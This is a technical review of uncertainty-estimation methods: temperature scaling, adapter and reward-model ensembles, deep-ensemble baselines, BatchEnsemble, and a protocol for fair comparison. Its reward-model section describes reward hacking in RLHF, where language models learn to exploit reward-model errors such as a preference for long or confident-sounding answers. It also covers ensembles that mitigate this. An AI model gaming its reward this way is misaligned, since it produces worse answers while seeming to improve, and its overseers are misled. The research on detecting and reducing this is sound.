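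Suppose a model is asked for a random number from 1 to 10. It outputs "7" with a probability of 0.91 and each of the other nine numbers with a probability of 0.01. Another 100,000 tokens, all invalid answers, have a probability of one in ten billion each.

| Temperature | Valid answers | Share of "7" among valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 100% | 91% |
| 2 | 65% | 51% |
| 3 | 6% | 33% |

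A temperature high enough to make the ten numbers nearly equally likely also makes the model produce nonsense, because it flattens the probabilities of all tokens regardless of which ones should be more likely.

Baldelli and colleagues found the same problem in 12 real models. They tried seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5 on 36 requests, and at a temperature of 3 no model gave valid answers more than 30% of the time. They then fine-tuned the models on other distributions, using either the exact probabilities of each next token or random draws from the distribution. The original models did worse than both fine-tuned versions in ten of the 12 cases, even when the researchers picked the best temperature for each request after seeing the results and ignored invalid answers.

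Fine-tuning reduced accuracy, mainly in arithmetic. The worst case was GPT-OSS-20B, whose accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 62% to 2% with one version and 3% with the other. The researchers suspect that training on short answers made the models less likely to reason at length.

### Ensembles of adapters

An ensemble of separately pretrained language models would multiply the largest cost in building one. Most work therefore starts from a single pretrained model and gives each member a low-rank adapter (LoRA), the same technique that Baldelli and colleagues used for fine-tuning. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction:

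$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, $B$ is 4,096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,096, so the adapter has only 131,072 weights. Five adapters take little storage, but an ensemble of five still must run the large model five times for each answer.

*LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023) reported that these ensembles consistently improved accuracy and uncertainty estimates. Their members probably vary less than those of an ordinary deep ensemble, because they all keep the same frozen weights and, in the standard recipe, LoRA's matrix $B$ starts at zero, so they begin with exactly the same predictions. In tests by Seligmann and colleagues, ensembles of fine-tuned language models gained almost nothing, and Kirsch's experiments suggest that disagreement between members also shrinks as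 models grow.

Bayesian adapters use a distribution over the weights of one adapter instead of several separate adapters. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues introduced Laplace-LoRA in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023). This method fine-tunes an adapter in the usual way and then fits a Laplace approximation around it, which they found considerably improved the calibration of fine-tuned models. BLoB (2024) instead learns the means and variances of the adapter's weights during fine-tuning, as in variational inference.

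A single adapter with a fitted temperature is an essential control for these methods. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the uncertainty in the adapter's weights gives the gap between their logits a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$. Averaging the probabilities over this distribution gives approximately

$$p \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu/T}}, \qquad T = \sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}$$

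A Bayesian adapter therefore acts much like a temperature above 1 that varies between inputs. With a gap of 2.94, the original confidence is 0.95. A variance of 1 lowers it to 0.92, and a variance of 4 lowers it to 0.86. If the variance were the same for every input, a single fitted temperature would have the same effect. The adapter can improve on a single temperature only if its variance is higher on the inputs where the model is more overconfident.

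Fine-tuning a model on a small dataset usually makes it very overconfident, so almost any method that lowers confidence will look good compared with an adapter whose confidence has not been corrected.

### Ensembles of reward models

In RLHF, an ensemble can protect the training process instead of estimating confidence in an answer. The reward model learns from pairs of answers, and the usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

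$$\mathbb{P}(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Training then steers the language model towards higher reward, and so towards answers that the reward model overrates. Past some point, the reward keeps rising while the answers actually get worse. This overoptimization, or reward hacking, is a dataset shift that the training itself causes.

An ensemble can make the reward more conservative. One rule uses the members' lowest score, and another takes their average score and subtracts a multiple of the variance between members. Suppose three reward models score one answer 5, 5 and 5, and another 9, 8 and 1. The second answer has the higher average, 6 against 5, but the lowest-score rule ranks the first higher.

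Such rules need the members' scores to be on a common scale. Adding 10 to all of one member's scores doesn't change its predicted preferences, which depend only on the differences between scores, but it would stop that member from ever having the lowest score. Subtracting each member's average score on a shared set of answers removes the offset.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested both rules using a larger reward model in place of human judgement, so that they could measure true quality. They also tested the rules with 25% of the training labels made wrong. When the language model generated many answers and kept the one with the highest reward, the rules almost eliminated overoptimization and improved performance by up to 70%. With reinforcement learning, the rules reduced overoptimization, and combining them with a small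 penalty for moving away from the original model prevented it.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reached a less favourable conclusion. Reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary test data could give very different rewards once a language model was training against them. Ensembles did better than single reward models, and they did best when their members came from separate pretraining runs instead of sharing one pretrained model. But even these ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because their members sometimes made the same mistakes. If all three reward models in the example overrated long answers, they might score a long, useless one 9, 9 and 9. The variance would be zero, so neither rule would lower the answer's score.

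Overconfidence can be a shared mistake of this kind. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that the reward models used in RLHF tend to favour answers that state high confidence, whatever their quality. Averaging several reward models with this preference would preserve it, so the language model would still learn to sound confident. Leng and colleagues change the reward to remove the preference.

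## Why have these baselines lasted, and how should a new method be compared with them?

Both baselines are easy to use, and few methods match a deep ensemble that makes the same number of predictions per input. The baselines have also lasted because several new methods that seemed to beat an older one had only been compared with a poorly trained or poorly calibrated version of it.

### What the two baselines cost

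Fredsgaard and Schmidt note that an ensemble of $M$ networks takes about $M$ times as much computation to train and to run as a single network. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026), training one ResNet-18 took 15 minutes and training four took 75. The four networks had 45 million weights in total, compared with 11 million for one. For a model in heavy use, the extra predictions usually take more computation than the extra training, because every input needs $M$ predictions.

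A temperature takes a fraction of a second to fit and adds almost no computation to a prediction. Its main drawback is that it needs held-out data, which the network could otherwise have trained on.

### Little to tune and nothing to redesign

A deep ensemble uses the settings of a single network and adds only the choice of $M$. Temperature scaling has no settings to choose, since the temperature is fitted to held-out data. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) compared deep ensembles with seven alternatives and found that other methods need much more care. To make variational inference work, they started from a trained network, shrank one term of the objective by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000, and used a second optimizer for the variances. The best noise scale for a Laplace approximation varied from 0.02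 to 0.48 between networks on CIFAR and was 6.8 on ImageNet. They left out one published sampler because they could not reproduce its results.

Neither baseline requires a change to the network's design, whereas SNGP replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process and constrains the other layers so that inputs far apart stay far apart inside the network. Gillis and Trappenberg rate its uncertainty estimates as equal to a deep ensemble's, with close to the computation of one network, so a user who can make these changes may prefer it.

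Simple methods are also easier to move to new tasks. Nado, Band and colleagues (2021) released *Uncertainty Baselines*, a shared collection of 83 implementations covering 19 methods and nine tasks. It included 11 methods for CIFAR but only three for CLINC, a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant. Those three were deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and SNGP.

Deep ensembles have lasted partly because they perform better than Monte Carlo dropout. Convenience alone cannot explain it, since Monte Carlo dropout is about as simple and takes less compute to train.

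### Why every method needs its own temperature

Comparing methods by log-likelihood (NLL with the sign reversed) can be misleading when some are better calibrated than others. Suppose each of two methods gives the same confidence on every example of a two-class problem.

| Method | Accuracy | Confidence | NLL | NLL with its own temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.552 | 0.423 |
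| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Method B looks better at first, but fitting a temperature to each method reverses the ranking. Ashukha and colleagues therefore compare methods only after this step. They fit the temperature on half of the test set, calculate the log-likelihood on the other half, then swap the halves, and they average the results over five random splits. Because they fit the temperature on test data, every network can train on the full training set.

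The same reversal occurred on ImageNet with test-time augmentation, which gives each network a differently cropped and flipped copy of the image. Augmentation made deep ensembles more accurate but worsened their negative log-likelihood (NLL) when no temperature was fitted. After temperature scaling, it improved the NLL of an ensemble of 50 networks from 0.788 to 0.739.

Fitting temperatures also removed much of the apparent advantage of Bayesian methods. On CIFAR-10, a single ordinary network came close to dropout, variational inference and the Laplace approximation for every design except VGG, an older type of image classifier. For a 110-layer ResNet, the NLL was 0.150 for one network, compared with 0.144 for variational inference and 0.153 for Laplace, which each averaged ten predictions. A deep ensemble of ten networks reached 0.112. Fitting temperatures can also help deep ensembles, which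 moved up to first place for two of the four designs on CIFAR-100.

Ashukha and colleagues also warn against ranking models by how well confidence separates their mistakes from their correct predictions. Suppose one model makes 100 mistakes, 60 of them at low confidence. If a second model corrects exactly those 60, its remaining 40 mistakes are all confident. Its confidence then separates mistakes from correct predictions less well, even though it makes fewer mistakes.

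### How many networks is a method worth?

A difference of 0.02 in NLL is hard to interpret, so Ashukha and colleagues express performance as a number of networks. The deep ensemble equivalent of a method is the size of the smallest deep ensemble that performs at least as well:

$$\text{DEE}(k) = \min\bigl\{\,\ell \ge 1 : \text{NLL}_{\text{ensemble}}(\ell) \le \text{NLL}_{\text{method}}(k)\,\bigr\}$$

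Here $k$ is the number of predictions that the method averages, and both NLLs use fitted temperatures. Scores can be fractional because they are interpolated between whole numbers of networks. To measure the ensembles, the researchers trained 1,024 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and another 50 on ImageNet.

Three of the methods in the next table collect networks from a single training run by repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate. Snapshot ensembles save one network at the end of each long cycle. Cyclical Langevin dynamics adds noise and saves three per cycle. Fast geometric ensembling uses short cycles around an already trained network. Each method averages 100 predictions on CIFAR and 50 on ImageNet.

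| Method | CIFAR-10, VGG | CIFAR-100, WideResNet | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot ensemble | 33.8 | 20.0 | 4.2 |
| Cyclical Langevin dynamics | 10.5 | 18.8 | not tested |
| Fast geometric ensemble | 5.8 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| SWAG | 4.6 | 6.0 | not tested |
| Variational inference | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Laplace approximation | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.1 | 1.5 | not tested |

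For example, an ensemble of 50 snapshots had an NLL of 0.830 on ImageNet, compared with 0.935 for one ordinary network and 0.823 for an ensemble of five. By interpolation, the 50 snapshots were equivalent to an ensemble of 4.2 ordinary networks, but they need about 12 times as many forward passes per prediction.

The one clear exception was a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, where about 70 snapshots matched a deep ensemble of 100 networks. Ashukha and colleagues suspect that the ensemble's members needed longer training or a different learning-rate schedule.

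The methods based on learning-rate cycles look better for someone who retrains often and makes few predictions. On CIFAR, they typically matched a deep ensemble with a fifth to a half of the training. But they needed up to 25 times as much computation for predictions, and poorly chosen settings could eliminate their training advantage. All these results are for in-distribution images, so they do not show how the methods rank under distribution shift.

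Test-time augmentation was a strong alternative to ensembling that researchers had often overlooked. A single ResNet-50 that averaged its predictions over 50 random crops reached an NLL of 0.805 on ImageNet, the same as an ensemble of ten networks without augmentation. Variational inference and the Laplace approximation did not improve on the ordinary network when they also used 50 crops, reaching 0.805 and 0.809.

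### Rivals that nobody had trained properly

Weak baselines can make a new method look like progress. Mukhoti and colleagues examined four Bayesian methods with reported improvements over earlier work on the standard regression datasets. The new networks were trained until they stopped improving, but the published dropout results came from an older setting that stopped after 40 passes through the data because it was meant to compare training times. Some of the papers compared their methods directly with these dropout results, and others with methods that had been judged against them.

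Mukhoti and colleagues trained the dropout networks for 4,000 passes and chose the dropout rate and noise level on validation data. The table gives the NLL on six of their nine datasets for dropout and three of the newer methods.

| Dataset | Dropout, 40 passes | Dropout, 4,000 passes and tuned | Variational matrix Gaussian | Horseshoe prior | Matrix version of probabilistic backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
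| Boston housing | 2.46 | 2.40 | 2.46 | 2.54 | 2.54 |
| Concrete | 3.04 | 2.93 | 3.01 | 3.09 | 3.04 |
| Energy | 1.99 | 1.21 | 1.06 | 2.66 | 1.01 |
| Naval propulsion | −3.80 | −4.45 | −2.46 | −5.52 | −4.85 |
| Protein | 2.89 | 2.87 | 2.84 | 2.89 | 2.77 |
| Yacht | 1.55 | 1.25 | 1.30 | 2.33 | 1.64 |

The variational matrix Gaussian had a lower NLL than the old dropout results on five of the nine datasets, but it beat properly trained dropout on only two. Dropout did far worse than the horseshoe prior on Naval propulsion and worse than the matrix Gaussian on Energy, although Mukhoti and colleagues write that it was second only to the matrix version of probabilistic backpropagation on the datasets it did not win.

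The first paper on deep ensembles also compared its method with the old dropout results. Its ensembles of five would have lost to the retrained dropout networks on Concrete and Energy but still won easily on Naval propulsion. The retrained networks had extra tuning that the ensembles did not get.

Nado and colleagues built their collection to make such mistakes less likely. They blame poor comparisons on the computing power that tuning requires, papers that include too few baselines, and poorly documented code. Each implementation covers a whole experiment, from loading the data to measuring the results, and they provide trained models and results over several random seeds. The team included the inventors of deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. They left out the labels in their example chart of eight methods on ImageNet so that readers would not treat it as a ranking.

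Berta and colleagues describe a similar problem in post-hoc calibration, where small and inconsistent experiments let two papers reach opposite conclusions about the same method.

### Can the members share their weights?

BatchEnsemble is one of the best-known attempts to get the benefits of an ensemble at nearly the cost of one network. Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, gave all the members a shared weight matrix $W$ in each layer. Member $i$ multiplies it, entry by entry, by a matrix built from two short vectors of its own:

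$$W_i = W \circ \left(r_i s_i^{\top}\right)$$

If $W$ is 512 × 512, it contains 262,144 weights, and each member adds only 1,024. Multiplying by $r_i$ and $s_i$ amounts to rescaling the layer's inputs and outputs, so the hardware can compute all the members' predictions in one pass.

Wen and colleagues reported that their four-member ensemble ran three times as fast as an ordinary one of the same size and used a third of the memory. The table gives their accuracy results.

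| Dataset | One network | Monte Carlo dropout | BatchEnsemble | Ordinary ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.31% | 95.72% | 95.94% | 96.30% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.32% | 78.89% | 80.32% | 81.02% |

BatchEnsemble achieved about two thirds of the ordinary ensemble's gain on CIFAR-10 and three quarters on CIFAR-100. It was also better calibrated than dropout as image corruption grew stronger. But it trained for 50% more passes than the single network, because each member saw only part of the data in each pass. The longer training may account for some of the gain.

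Zamyatin and colleagues found almost no gain. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using five random seeds and four members per ensemble, and tested them on ordinary images and on images with the strongest corruptions. In the table, "disagreement" means the epistemic part of the entropy split.

| Method | NLL, ordinary | ECE, ordinary | NLL, corrupted | ECE, corrupted | Disagreement, corrupted |
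|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.237 | 0.034 | 2.545 | 0.323 | – |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.230 | 0.032 | 2.357 | 0.308 | 0.008 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.210 | 0.021 | 2.054 | 0.251 | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.152 | 0.007 | 1.682 | 0.206 | 0.176 |

BatchEnsemble performed much like a single network, and its members hardly disagreed. In another test, with small networks on MNIST, the members almost always predicted the same class and had nearly identical weights. BatchEnsemble also saved little training time, taking 61 minutes compared with 75 for the deep ensemble when every member was trained on all the data. These results do not include fitted temperatures, which would probably narrow the gaps in NLL and ECE on ordinary images.

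Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the conflict with the 2020 results largely to scale. The 2020 networks were wider and deeper and trained for much longer, and the single networks were also better than usual. Zamyatin and colleagues suspect that much of the reported gain came from the larger networks and little from ensembling, but they did not repeat the original experiment at its full size.

A second re-examination reached the opposite conclusion on other kinds of data. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) used five tabular datasets and two time series, with small networks and ten ensemble members. BatchEnsemble matched or beat deep ensembles on most measures and usually beat Monte Carlo dropout. On census income data, it had the best accuracy, NLL and Brier score. However, nearly all the methods performed about equally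 well on several of the smaller datasets, so matching a deep ensemble there is weak evidence that a method is good.

Blørstad and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks make it hard for BatchEnsemble's members to differ, because these networks already reuse the same weights across an image. They acknowledge that this does not explain the failure on MNIST, where the networks were not convolutional. The starting values may also matter. Zamyatin and colleagues drew the members' vectors from a distribution centred on 1, so the members started out fairly similar. Blørstad and colleagues used random signs instead, but neither study compared the two choices.

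For now, BatchEnsemble is a reasonable option for small networks on tabular data, but it is not a dependable replacement for a deep ensemble on images. It takes little computation to check whether its members' predictions ever differ.

### A protocol for comparing a new method

1. Compare methods at equal training cost and again at equal prediction cost. Snapshot ensembles needed less training than deep ensembles on CIFAR but up to 25 times as much computation to use.
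2. Give every method the same data and the same effort in tuning. Longer training and better settings lowered the NLL of Monte Carlo dropout on Energy from 1.99 to 1.21. Similarly, energy-based scaling lost its reported advantage under shift once temperature scaling could use the same extra images.
3. Fit a temperature for every method, including the baselines. Without one, test-time augmentation seemed to harm deep ensembles on ImageNet. For tests under shift, fit the temperature on unshifted data, since users rarely have labels for the shifted data.
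4. Report accuracy and a proper score beside ECE. One form of histogram binning improved ECE on ImageNet while cutting accuracy by 74 percentage points.
5. Include realistic shifts as well as artificial ones. Unfamiliar subtypes lowered networks' confidence less than artificial corruption did for the same loss of accuracy.
6. Repeat the training with several random seeds and report the spread. Zamyatin and colleagues set a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images and measured how many house numbers it also accepted. The share was 32% for one network and 30% for BatchEnsemble, with margins of error of six or seven points, so a single run could have put either method ahead.
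7. Add a single larger network as a control. Abe and colleagues found that one wide network could match an ensemble of four smaller ones on both ordinary and shifted images. If the new method averages many predictions, also test an ordinary network that averages over the same number of random crops.

The deep ensemble equivalent makes it easier to weigh a method's results against the computation it needs. Suppose a new method takes twice as much training as one network, needs only one network's computation for each prediction, and matches an ensemble of three networks. Compared with that ensemble, it saves a third of the training computation and two thirds of the prediction computation. But if a single network given the same training and prediction computation also matches an ensemble of three, the new method has no advantage on this measure.
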